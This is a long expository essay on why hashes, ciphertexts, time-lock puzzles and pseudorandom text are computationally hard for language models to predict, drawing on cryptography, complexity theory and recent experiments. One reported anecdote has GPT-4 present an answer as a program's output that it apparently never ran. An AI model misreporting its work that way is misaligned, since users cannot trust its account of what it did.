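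The Bitcoin network shows roughly how large a search people can carry out. Its miners compete for payments by applying SHA-256 twice to slightly different inputs until one of them gets a result below a target value. A number called the difficulty sets the target, and it rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At that difficulty, a success takes about 6.2 × 10²³ attempts on average. The network is designed to have one success every ten minutes, so its hash rate is about 10²¹ attempts a second, or nearly 2⁷⁰.

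The rate changes from month to month. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts the 30-day average in the third quarter at about 9.4 × 10²⁰, down from 1.066 × 10²¹ in the first. These changes hardly matter here, because a network that is 10% faster can search a space only 0.14 bits larger in the same time.

Miners' income also gives a rough price for hashing. In mid-November they earned 28 to 30 dollars a day for every 10¹⁵ hashes a second, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026). At 29 dollars, the 2⁶⁰ tests that were useless against a 128-bit key would cost about 40 cents. The table applies the November hash rate and this price to several kinds of plaintext. "Keyboard characters" are the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard.

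| Plaintext | Entropy | Time to try every candidate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random lowercase letters | 37.6 bits | less than a billionth of a second | far below a cent |
| 8 random keyboard characters | 52.6 bits | 6 millionths of a second | a fifth of a cent |
| 12 random keyboard characters | 78.8 bits | 9 minutes | $180,000 |
| 16 random keyboard characters | 105.1 bits | 1,300 years | $15 trillion |
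| Random 128-bit key | 128 bits | 10 billion years | $10²⁰ |

These figures only indicate scale, because Bitcoin mining machines can't test passwords. On this scale, common passwords take very little computation to predict, while random keys are infeasible to find. If the whole network searched for one 128-bit key for a century before the first digit appeared, the average loss would fall by about a millionth of a bit. If it waited to see some digits before searching, the loss would still be about 27 bits.

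Bitcoin mining also provides some evidence that SHA-256 has no easy shortcut. *Bitcoin Kurs* put the price of a bitcoin in late November about a quarter below the estimated average cost of producing one, so a miner who needed noticeably fewer attempts than other miners would have a large advantage. This evidence is limited because miners can choose their inputs freely and only need a hash below a target. For example, a method that found true preimages in 2²⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery in cryptography but would not help miners.

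### Several plaintexts with the same hash

There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some inputs must share one. A participant in the thread under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* points out that a correct predictor would have to find all the plaintexts that fit a hash. The ideal predictor then gives each of them a share of the probability. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of plaintext *x* before anyone has seen the hash, known as its prior probability, then after seeing the hash *h* the predictor assigns

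*P*(*x* given *h*) = *P*(*x*) / (the sum of *P*(*y*) over every plaintext *y* with hash *h*).

Plaintexts with a different hash get probability zero. If exactly two plausible plaintexts match and one was three times as likely as the other beforehand, they get probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the ideal loss is 0.811 bits, as it was for the source that printed A three quarters of the time. Inverting the hash function doesn't reveal which of the two a person wrote, so the predictor also has to estimate how likely people are to write each one.

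When a SHA-256 hash is followed by a short English plaintext, the ideal predictor can be virtually certain of the plaintext from the hash. A sentence of 100 characters takes up 800 bits in a typical encoding, so an average of 2⁵⁴⁴ strings of that length share each hash, but nearly all of them are gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that English has an entropy of roughly one bit per letter, which would make about 2¹⁰⁰ sentences of this length plausible. The chance that another plausible sentence has the same hash is then about one in 2¹⁵⁶.

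By the same estimate, however, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible pages of 1,000 characters, and around 2⁷⁴⁴ of them share each hash. Even a predictor with unlimited computation would have a loss of about 744 bits on the page after reading its hash, compared with 1,000 bits without it. A 256-bit hash can't lower the average ideal loss on what follows by more than 256 bits. Long documents therefore remain mostly unpredictable because their hashes contain too little information, as well as because predictors have too little computation.

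### Producing a valid pair

Yudkowsky contrasts GPT with a GAN, whose generator selects the plaintext itself and so needs only one hash computation to produce each valid pair of hash and plaintext.

A language model can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from its own predicted probabilities and adding it to the text. Suppose the model has learned from a list of random 128-bit keys, each preceded by its SHA-256 hash. An efficient predictor can do no better than give every hexadecimal digit of a new hash a probability of 1/16, so the model prints 64 random digits. These look like a hash, but the model must then find a key that matches them, which is as hard as inverting a hash it was given. There is probably no such key, because the 2¹²⁸ possible keys produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. The chance that the random digits are the hash of any key is therefore at most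 1 in 2¹²⁸.

A predictor with unlimited computation would generate only valid pairs, because it would assign zero probability to a hash that no key produces. A GAN's generator can sample from exactly the same distribution by choosing keys at random and hashing them. It can do this even though it can't calculate the probability of each next digit given the earlier ones, which would require knowing the hashes of all the keys it might have chosen. Sampling from a distribution can therefore be easy even when predicting it token by token is infeasible.

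The sample-maker loses this advantage if somebody else supplies the hash. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, notes that a conditional GAN, which has to complete a given text in a way that looks human, faces an even harder task than a next-token predictor. The GAN has to pick one plaintext, while a predictor that doesn't know the plaintext can spread its probability over the candidates.

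### Whether guessing ahead can help

In a forum discussion of the post, two participants disagreed about whether a language model might learn the sample-maker's method anyway. One described how a model could privately pick a set of phrases, compute their hashes, drop each phrase whose hash didn't match the digits as they appeared, and print a phrase that remained. This participant argued that training would remove the method even from a model that started with it, because the digits in training come from a hash that someone else made, and the model's own phrases are almost always wrong.

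The other participant objected that guessing ahead still has some value, since a model that raises its chance of knowing the correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ has improved its predictions. It might have learned the method on text that was easier to guess. The first participant replied that the per-character base rate, which gives every symbol the same probability, outweighs the guess because 10⁻¹⁰ is so much smaller than 1/64. The 1/64 applies to a hash written with 64 different symbols, and for hexadecimal digits it would be 1/16.

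Suppose a model has one guess at the plaintext, which is right with probability 10⁻¹⁰. It gives half its probability to the hash digit that this guess implies and spreads the rest evenly over the other fifteen. The implied digit is correct about one time in sixteen, by coincidence, and the model's average loss is about 4.7 bits per digit. If it gave all sixteen digits equal probability, its loss would be only 4 bits.

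A more careful model could stay very close to the base rate and rely on its guess only after several digits have matched it. Each matching digit multiplies the odds that the guess is right by about 16, so after nine the odds would be about seven to one in its favour. But one of the first few digits almost always rules the guess out. Used optimally, the guess lowers the average loss on the whole hash by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ bits. The benefit is real, as the objector said, but it would have little effect on training beside the much larger improvements available elsewhere.

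Guessing the plaintext in advance greatly reduces a predictor's loss when the earlier text leaves few possibilities. If a page announces a commitment to either "Party A will win" or "Party B will win", with no random string added, a predictor can hash both sentences before the first digit appears. It then has a loss of 1 bit at the first digit where the two hashes differ, and none on the rest of the hash or on the sentence. A predictor that treats the hash as random digits has a loss of 256 bits on it. The participants largely came to agree on this, since the one who defended the base rate had said from the start that the argument requires a high-entropy plaintext.

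Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, expects that a mind with limited computation would not devote much of it to modelling a list of random numbers in detail, especially if reversing the process that generated them seemed to require a great deal of computation.

In a separate discussion, one participant expected that a model trained on very weak hashes, each followed by its preimage, would learn to invert the hash, even though whoever wrote the text had only computed it forwards. Another replied that with a strong hash the model would learn something easier, and proposed varying the strength to see where the model's behaviour changes. Neither reported running the experiment.

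The participant who proposed it also mentioned having seen language models write text backwards. They argued that a model could, in theory, hold a plaintext in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text), work out the hash, and print the hash before the plaintext. The model would have to compute at least the first digit of the hash before printing anything, and SHA-256 produces no digit of its output until it has finished all its rounds.

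## Plaintexts followed by their hashes

When the plaintext comes first, a predictor can compute the hash from it without inverting anything. For example, an appendix to *Algorithmically Presented Numbers and Canonical Representations in Cryptographic Protocols* (2026) gives the text "3.14" followed by its SHA-256 hash, which begins with 2efff126. A laptop can compute this hash in about a microsecond and so reach the ideal loss of zero. A language model that has to predict each digit immediately may still have a loss of the full 256 bits.

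The same appendix defines a toy hash that is much easier to predict. It multiplies the code of the first character by 1, the second by 2 and so on, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after division by 256. The codes for "3.14" are 51, 46, 49 and 52, which give a total of 498 and a hash of 242. A network can do all the multiplications at once because none depends on another, whereas each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before.

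File checksums are the most common text of this kind. A website that distributes software often publishes a hash of each file so that users can detect a damaged or altered download. The page usually gives only the file's name, which doesn't determine the hash, so even the ideal loss can be as high as 256 bits for a predictor that has never seen the file. The ideal loss is zero only if the earlier text contains the file. For a common word such as "hello", a model may have memorised the hash and not need to compute it.

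### The 64 rounds of SHA-256

SHA-256 pads the plaintext and divides it into 512-bit blocks. It keeps its intermediate results in eight 32-bit registers, labelled A to H, which start at fixed values. Each round updates the registers using bitwise operations, addition and predefined constants (*System Password Security*, 2025). Each block goes through 64 rounds, and the final contents of the registers, joined together, form the hash.

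In each round, six registers copy the value of a neighbour, and only A and E get new values. The new A is the sum of seven numbers, with any overflow beyond 32 bits dropped: the old H, a constant, a number derived from the plaintext, and four different mixtures of bits from the other registers. A short calculation gives the new E from the new A and the old register values. Each round therefore produces, in effect, one new 32-bit number that depends on the previous eight. The hash of a one-block plaintext is equivalent to the last eight of these numbers, from rounds 57 to 64.

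A predictor that can complete only the first 56 rounds computes none of those eight numbers, and as far as anyone knows its loss is 256 bits. Each further round reduces the loss by 32 bits, because the predictor can combine its own results with the digits already in the text. The loss is 224 bits with 57 rounds, 128 bits with 60, and zero with all 64.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, using only the results of the layers below it. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow puts the depth of the leading models at about a hundred layers. That allows roughly one and a half layers for each round of SHA-256, and a round includes a sum of seven numbers in which a carry can travel through all 32 bits. This comparison doesn't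 prove that the function won't fit, because one layer can do several logical operations. The digits of the hash don't help much, since they give the model more positions to work on in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of steps.

Longer plaintexts need more depth, because each block starts from the register values that the previous block produced. Hashing a one-megabyte file takes about a million sequential rounds, which a laptop can do in a few milliseconds.

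### Jonathan Marcus's argument

In *LLMs and computation complexity*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Jonathan Marcus compared two sentences for a language model to complete. The first says that the richest country in North America is the United States of something, and the second begins "The SHA1 of 'abc123', iterated 500 times, is". SHA-1 has 80 rounds, so the second sentence takes 40,000 rounds in sequence. A model does the same amount of computation for every token, and Marcus concluded that it could never complete the second sentence correctly. If it could, he argued, every problem would be solvable in constant time. He agreed that predicting the Internet perfectly would require superintelligence, but he took this as a reason why a language model could not do it.

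Marcus also tried some smaller problems on GPT-4. It multiplied a 3-by-3 matrix by itself correctly when it wrote out the steps, but got every entry wrong when he told it not to. He then asked it to find four numbers in a list that added up to a target. Its first answer included a number that wasn't on the list. When he let it show its work, it wrote a program and presented a correct answer as the program's output. A commenter doubted that GPT-4 could run programs, so Marcus ran this one himself and got a different answer. He concluded that the correct answer was probably luck, since his list contained 50 numbers between 1 and 100.

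The main objection to his argument was that "constant" means constant for a given network. One commenter asked him to imagine a network containing a circuit for SHA-1, repeated 500 times. It would complete the sentence in a single pass, but this wouldn't imply that it could solve problems of every size, because more iterations would need a larger network. Marcus accepted this and compared it with his own ability to multiply numbers up to 20 in his head.

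Another commenter replied that this makes little difference in practice, because the network has to grow as fast as the problem and GPT is not nearly big enough. A third suggested asking how large a network must be to solve a problem of a given size, or what size of problem is beyond any network that people could afford. This seems to be the most useful form of Marcus's argument. A network that used one layer for each round of SHA-1 would need 40,000 layers to complete his sentence.

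*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* shows that such circuits are possible. Its author chose all the weights of a transformer so that it computes SHA-256, building each operation in the hash function from standard layers. Addition was the most laborious operation. A transformer can't stop early when there is nothing left to carry, so the network adds the carried bits back in 32 times for every sum. The complete network takes 26,000 lines of code and produces the correct hash of "hello world". The author didn't try to keep the network shallow, so the construction doesn't establish the smallest number of layers that would work.

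### What written steps add

A model can avoid the depth limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps as the input length *n* grows.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
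| About *n* | All patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and some others |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly those in P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The proof for P simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token per step. It assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) and small changes to the usual design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be intractable in practice. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result by Li and colleagues for networks that store numbers at fixed precision.

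These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they are relevant to chains like Marcus's, in which the number of iterations can grow. They don't settle whether a network can compute a single SHA-256 hash of a short plaintext. Even for such chains, the limit is conjectural, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model loses its written steps. One task was to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. As with a hash, the obvious method is to apply each step to the result of the previous one. Four-layer transformers that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Transformers trained without written steps succeeded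 only on short sequences, though adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. *Ceiling of a Task* also proves that meaningless filler tokens can't replace the written results on tasks of this kind, assuming they lie outside TC⁰.

Fortnow argues that polynomial time reasonably describes what current systems can compute, even though a single pass is shallow. The next state of a Turing machine follows from its current state by a very shallow calculation, so a model can simulate the machine by writing down one state after another and keeping only the latest. More directly, the model can write a program and run it. Fortnow gives the example of multiplying large numbers, which neural networks do badly but can easily write code for.

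For a short plaintext, a model could record the new values of A and E in each round of SHA-256 using 16 hexadecimal digits, or 1,024 digits in all. It would need another 384 digits for the numbers that the later rounds derive from the plaintext. With a tool that runs code, it could compute the hash with one line of code.

Ordinary training on web text gives the model no opportunity to do either. The model has to predict the first digit of the hash immediately after the plaintext, and then each later digit with only the printed digits to help. A predictor that can do private work before stating its probabilities can achieve zero loss on the hash, but the lowest achievable loss may be 256 bits for a predictor limited to a single pass of fixed depth. Sometimes the text itself includes the steps, as in worked examples published by the US standards agency NIST. These list the registers after every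 round, and each line follows from the previous one by a short calculation.

### Whether training can find the function

Marcus accepted that a network could contain SHA-1, but he couldn't see how training would put it there. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if an imperfect version of the function predicts better than chance. But an almost correct version of a hash function usually gives a completely wrong answer. A network that has learned the first 56 rounds of SHA-256 perfectly has the same loss as one that has learned nothing.

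Parity is a simpler function with the same difficulty. Suppose each training example is a string of *n* random bits, labeled 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden set *S* of positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. A small network can represent this function by adding up the bits in *S* and checking whether the total is odd. But if *S* has 100 positions and the network has learned only 99 of them, it is right exactly half the time, because the missing bit reverses the answer in half the examples.

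The gradient contains almost no information about *S*. Let χ(*x*) be the label of string *x*, written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, and let *g*(*x*) be the rate at which the network's output changes with a particular weight. The label affects the gradient for that weight only through the average of *g*(*x*)χ(*x*) over all strings. Any two different sets give labels that agree on exactly half of the strings, so the labels are uncorrelated. It follows that

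Σ (average of *g*χ)² = average of *g*²,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ possible sets. If the right-hand side is about 1, a typical set contributes only 2⁻ⁿ, and its effect on the gradient is about 2^(−*n*/2). At *n* = 100 that is roughly 10⁻¹⁵. The random error in a gradient estimated from *m* examples is about 1/√*m*, so detecting the effect would take about 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

Each example gives a linear equation for the unknown set *S*, so a program that solves simultaneous equations could find *S* from slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent can also learn parity if each example includes the running result after every position, because each result then depends only on the previous one and at most one new bit. Very small sets are easier to learn too, since there are far fewer of them.

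This calculation is about a typical set that the network isn't given in advance. SHA-256 is one published function, so the calculation doesn't prove that training can't produce it. A model can learn the steps from descriptions and worked examples, then carry them out in writing. It is much less clear how ordinary training could get a model to compute all 64 rounds in a single pass.

Research on multiplication suggests one way a model might learn to compute hashes without writing out the steps. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* compares a model given standard training with one trained on written steps that were gradually removed. The standard model failed to track how distant digits affect each other. The other model learned to do this internally, and the researchers could recover running sums from its activations. But multiplication has far fewer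 dependent steps than SHA-256 and is not designed to hide partial progress.

### Language models that compute hashes

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could carry out every step of MD5, an older hash function with 64 rounds and four 32-bit registers. In the main experiment, software tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in the right order and copy the registers correctly from one call to the next. One hash took 196 calls. The inputs included random strings so that the model couldn't recall the answers.

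On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a hash and 21 of these hashes were correct, a success rate of 62%. If errors occur independently, that rate over 196 calls corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call, whereas 99% accuracy would give a success rate of only 14%. Another 71 runs on those servers never produced a hash, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. Some of them were development runs that Pai and Xian had abandoned, so the true rate is probably between 20% and 62%. On a second provider's servers, only two runs produced a hash and both were wrong. All these counts are provisional.

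The most common new error was putting the registers in the wrong order after a round. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. Written reasoning made the largest difference. When the experimenters removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, it usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same words to the visible part of its replies didn't help. Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning has to be in the channel the model normally uses for it.

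In a harder version, further copies of the model also did the arithmetic. The experimenters took three answers to each calculation and used the majority answer. The copies sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum overflowed, but voting corrected most of these errors, and the combined system could compute a hash without an exact calculator. Mistakes in copying the registers still caused most of the failures. The experiment shows that a model can compute a hash over a long series of written steps, but it doesn't test whether a model can predict the first digit in a single pass.

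*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes hashes in a test of when models need tools. The easy questions ask for hashes that a model may have memorised, such as the MD5 hash of "hello", and the hard ones use hash functions that the researchers invented. Across all 18 kinds of task in the test, including arithmetic and history, six open models without tools correctly answered an average of 69.4% of the easy questions and 15.5% of the hard ones. These averages are therefore weak evidence about hashing in particular. The paper classifies hashing as a test of what a model knows, alongside capital cities and historical dates. That makes sense for "hello", but a model has to compute the hash of a new string.

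### Time-lock puzzles

Some forward computations are long enough to defeat a laptop as well. In 1999 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, published a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He intended it to take about 35 years to solve, allowing for faster computers. The task was to calculate

2^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *t* is 79,685,186,856,218 and *n* is a 616-digit product of two primes. This means starting with 2 and squaring it almost 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers would finish hardly any sooner than one.

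Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years, at roughly 720,000 squarings a second. Another team was using hardware designed for fast squaring and expected to need only two months.

Rivest could compute the answer quickly because he knew the two primes, *p* and *q*. They let him replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which leaves only about 2,100 squarings. If a page printed the puzzle followed by its answer, the ideal loss on the answer would be zero, but a predictor without the primes would have to do all 80 trillion squarings before it could predict the first digit. A transformer could carry out the calculation by writing out the steps, but this would not make it any shorter. The number *t* has only 14 digits, and each additional digit makes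 the calculation about ten times as long, so the direct method does not run in polynomial time. Factoring *n* would make the long calculation unnecessary. With known methods, factoring would take far more work in total, but many computers could share the work.

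## Encrypted messages

Encryption scrambles a message into a ciphertext, which is easy to read with the right key and, if the cipher is good, infeasible to read without it. The key gives its holder the same kind of advantage that Rivest had in solving his own puzzle because he knew the two primes. Ciphertexts appear on the web in contests, programming tutorials and archives of old mailing lists, sometimes with the message printed underneath. Because a ciphertext contains the whole message, the gap between ideal and achievable loss can grow with the length of the text, whereas a SHA-256 hash contains at most 256 bits of information about a page.

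### The one-time pad

One cipher, the one-time pad, creates no gap. The sender and the receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender writes the message in bits and flips each bit where the key has a 1. With the key 1100, the message 0110 becomes 1010, and the receiver flips the same bits to get 0110 back.

Someone without the key learns only the length of the message. The ciphertext 1010 decrypts to 0000 with the key 1010 and to 1111 with the key 0101, and all 16 keys are equally likely. Whichever *n*-bit message the sender chooses, each of the 2ⁿ possible ciphertexts has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the ciphertext is as random as a series of coin tosses. The ideal loss on an encrypted megabyte is therefore 8 million bits, one for each bit of ciphertext, and an efficient predictor achieves it by giving each bit a probability of 1/2.

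In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Each key turns a given ciphertext into one message, so with fewer keys than messages, the ciphertext would rule some messages out. This makes the one-time pad impractical for most purposes, because two people who want to exchange a terabyte in secret must first share a terabyte of key.

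### A cipher with a 256-bit key

Modern ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) use a short key, often 256 bits long. In one common method, a program uses the key to scramble the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and joins the results into a long string called a keystream. It then encrypts the message by using the keystream like a one-time pad.

Suppose the message is a megabyte of English, or a million 8-bit characters. At Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, its entropy is about 1 million bits. The message and the 256-bit key together determine the ciphertext, so the ciphertext's entropy can exceed the message's by at most 256 bits, and for a text this long the difference is almost exactly 256 bits. An efficient predictor can't exploit the regularity of English, because the keystream masks it. As far as anyone knows, the predictor's loss is about 1 bit on every bit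 of the ciphertext, or 8 million bits in all.

The table gives the loss in bits when the message follows the ciphertext, assuming that both predictors know English equally well.

| Text | Ideal loss | Achievable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext from a one-time pad | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Message after it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ciphertext from a 256-bit key | 1,000,256 | about 8,000,000 |
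| Message after it | 0 | about 1,000,000 |

The gap of 7 million bits on the ciphertext comes from storing English at 8 bits a character when it contains only about one bit of information per character. Encryption programs such as PGP usually compress a message first. If compression reduces the megabyte to 2 million bits, the achievable loss on the ciphertext falls to about 2 million bits and the gap to about 1 million. With perfect compression there would be no gap on the ciphertext, since every key would turn it into plausible English. The gap on the message below it would remain, because a predictor with unlimited computation would have a loss of only 256 bits there, enough to identify the key, while an efficient predictor would still have a loss of about a million.

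### Unicity distance

A predictor with unlimited computation can find the key from surprisingly little ciphertext. It decrypts the text so far with all 2²⁵⁶ keys and discards every key that produces gibberish. There are 2^(8*N*) strings of *N* characters, and about 2^*N* of them are plausible English, so a wrong key produces plausible English with a probability of about 2^(−7*N*). The expected number of wrong keys that survive is therefore

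2²⁵⁶ × 2^(−7*N*) = 2^(256 − 7*N*).

For "Attack at dawn", which has 14 characters, about 2¹⁵⁸ wrong keys survive, so the message remains uncertain. The number falls to one at about 37 characters, a length Shannon called the unicity distance, and to about 2⁻⁹⁴ at 50 characters. The unicity distance equals the entropy of the key, here 256 bits, divided by the redundancy of each character, here 8 − 1 = 7 bits.

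Before this point, the predictor's loss is 8 bits per character, or about 293 bits in total. About 37 of these come from the English itself, and the other 256 come from uncertainty about the key. After this point, the predictor can decrypt everything so far, predict the next character as in any English text, and use the keystream to convert that prediction into one for the ciphertext. Its loss is then about 1 bit per character.

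These figures are averages, and they assume that wrong keys produce random strings. The opening of a text is also harder to predict than the middle. At 2 bits per character, the unicity distance would be about 43 characters.

With a one-time pad, the predictor never has enough ciphertext to determine the key, because each new character adds 8 bits of unknown key but only 7 bits of redundancy.

Unicity distance measures information and does not account for the work of finding the solution. Newspaper cryptograms, which people solve with a pencil, replace each letter with another, which allows 26! keys, or about 88 bits. A random letter has 4.7 bits and a letter of English has about 1, so the redundancy is about 3.7 bits per letter and the unicity distance is about 24 letters. A message under a 256-bit key needs about 13 more characters to have a unique solution, but trying all the keys at the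 Bitcoin network's rate of nearly 2⁷⁰ attempts a second would take about 3 × 10⁴⁸ years.

### Semantic security

In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced perfect secrecy with a weaker requirement that a cipher with a short key can meet. A cipher is semantically secure if an efficient algorithm given the ciphertext can work out almost nothing about the message beyond what it could work out from the message's length and its prior knowledge. An equivalent definition uses a game in which an opponent chooses two messages of equal length, a referee encrypts one of them at random, and the opponent guesses which. The cipher is secure if no efficient opponent can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. In *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2021), Haitner, Reingold and colleagues credit this approach with getting around Shannon's limit and providing the basis for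 the theory of pseudorandomness.

Semantic security implies that a ciphertext doesn't help an efficient predictor predict the message printed below it. Suppose the predictor had a noticeably lower loss on the message after reading the real ciphertext than after reading an encrypted row of zeros. An efficient opponent could then tell the two ciphertexts apart by measuring that loss, which semantic security rules out. So the predictor would do about as well if it encrypted a row of zeros itself and read that instead, even though the result contains no information about the message.

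A cipher's security alone does not determine the loss on its ciphertext. A cipher that output every bit twice would be equally secure, but half of its bits would be trivial to predict. The achievable loss of 8 million bits therefore depends on the assumption that the keystream looks random, which is stronger than assuming the cipher is secure.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a random seed of *k* bits into a longer string of *n* bits, which no efficient test can tell from true randomness. A test reads a string and answers yes or no. For a generator *G*, the difference

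|Pr[*D* says yes to *G*(seed)] − Pr[*D* says yes to a random string]|

must be negligible for every efficient test *D*.

Almost any program can serve as a test. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that can use random numbers. If it ran noticeably slower with a generator's numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would tell the two apart. They also describe how JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The keystream is made the same way. If the keystream passes every efficient test, so does the ciphertext. Otherwise, anyone could test the keystream by combining it with the same message and running the test that the ciphertext failed.

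A test with unlimited computation could generate the outputs of every seed and check whether a given string is among them. 256-bit seeds can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^(8,000,000) possible one-megabyte strings, so a truly random string would almost never match. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Haitner and colleagues explain that its pseudoentropy is the full 8 million bits, because no efficient test can distinguish it from a source with that much entropy.

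Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build one from any one-way function, so generators exist if one-way functions do.

### Yao's theorem

A generator must by definition pass every efficient test, whereas a language model only predicts what comes next. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient predictor, given the earlier bits of its output, can guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

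If a predictor guesses some bit of a generator's output correctly 51% of the time, it can be used to distinguish that output from random strings. A test that runs the predictor and accepts whenever the guess is right will accept 51% of the generator's outputs and 50% of random strings.

The other direction starts with an arbitrary test and turns it into a predictor. The proof is known as a hybrid argument:

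1. Suppose a test *D* says yes to the generator's output more often than to random strings, and the difference in probability is ε.
2. Make a series of mixtures, numbered 0 to *n*. Mixture *i* takes its first *i* bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses, so mixture 0 is completely random and mixture *n* is genuine output.
3. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that *D* says yes to mixture *i*. The probabilities rise by ε in total over *n* steps, so at least one step, from *p*ᵢ₋₁ to *p*ᵢ, is a rise of at least ε/*n*. The two mixtures on either side of it differ only in bit *i*.
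4. To predict bit *i*, take the *i* − 1 bits before it, add a coin toss as a guess at bit *i*, and fill the rest of the string with more coin tosses. Run *D* on the result. If it says yes, predict the guessed bit, and if it says no, predict the opposite.

This prediction is right with probability 1/2 + *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, which is at least 1/2 + ε/*n*.

For example, suppose a generator has four output bits and *D* outputs yes on mixtures 0 to 4 with probabilities of 50%, 51%, 51%, 57% and 58%. The largest rise is at the third bit. When the guess at that bit is right, the string comes from mixture 3, and *D* outputs yes 57% of the time. In mixture 2 the third bit is random, so it matches the right value half of the time. Since *D* outputs yes on only 51% of mixture 2, it must output yes on 45% of the strings with a wrong third bit. The predictor therefore keeps 57% of right guesses and reverses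 55% of wrong ones, which makes it correct 56% of the time. If it gave its chosen bit a probability of 0.56, its average loss would be about 0.99 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

Predicting the next bit is as general a test of randomness as any other, because if an efficient program could detect a pattern in a keystream, some efficient predictor could use it to predict the next bit. This holds whether the predictor reads left to right or right to left, since reversing a string is efficient and can't help a test.

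This generality weakens the guarantee, because the test's advantage is divided by *n*. A test with a 1% advantage on a megabyte guarantees only a predictor that beats a coin toss by about one part in a billion on a single bit. That is enough for the theorem, because a negligible quantity multiplied by *n* is still negligible, but the improvement would be too small to notice in a language model's loss.

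### The best efficient model of pseudorandom text

Two results from 2026 apply this theory to whole models. Finzi and colleagues consider programs that can, within a time limit, assign a probability to any string and draw strings with those probabilities. They choose the program with the smallest sum of length and average log loss. Its average log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the text looks random to an observer with limited computation. Its length is the epiplexity, their measure of how much structure such an observer can learn.

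They prove that if a generator stretches *k* bits into *n*, and no efficient test has an advantage above ε, then with polynomial time

*n* − 2 − *n*ε < time-bounded entropy ≤ *n* + *c*

and

epiplexity ≤ *c* + *n*ε,

where *c* is a constant.

The proof limits how often a model can beat coin tossing by at least *t* bits, which requires giving the actual string a probability of at least 2^(−(*n*−*t*)). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(*n*−*t*) strings can have one that high, and a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2^(−*t*). Checking whether a string is among them is an efficient test, so the generator's output is among them with probability at most 2^(−*t*) + ε. Adding up these bounds for *t* from 1 to *n* shows that the model saves less than 1 + *n*ε bits on average. The limit on epiplexity follows because a very short program can give every string the same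 probability, and a longer one can't reduce the loss enough to make up for its extra length.

If *n*ε is small, a megabyte generated from a 256-bit seed therefore has a time-bounded entropy of almost 8 million bits and hardly any structure to learn. In Shannon's theory, a fixed calculation can never increase entropy, but here the generator turns 256 bits of randomness into 8 million bits of apparent randomness. Each output still has a short description, namely the seed and the generator's program. The model can't use this description because it must assign probabilities without knowing the seed. The theorem concerns seeds of growing length, so it guarantees nothing about AES, whose key length is fixed.

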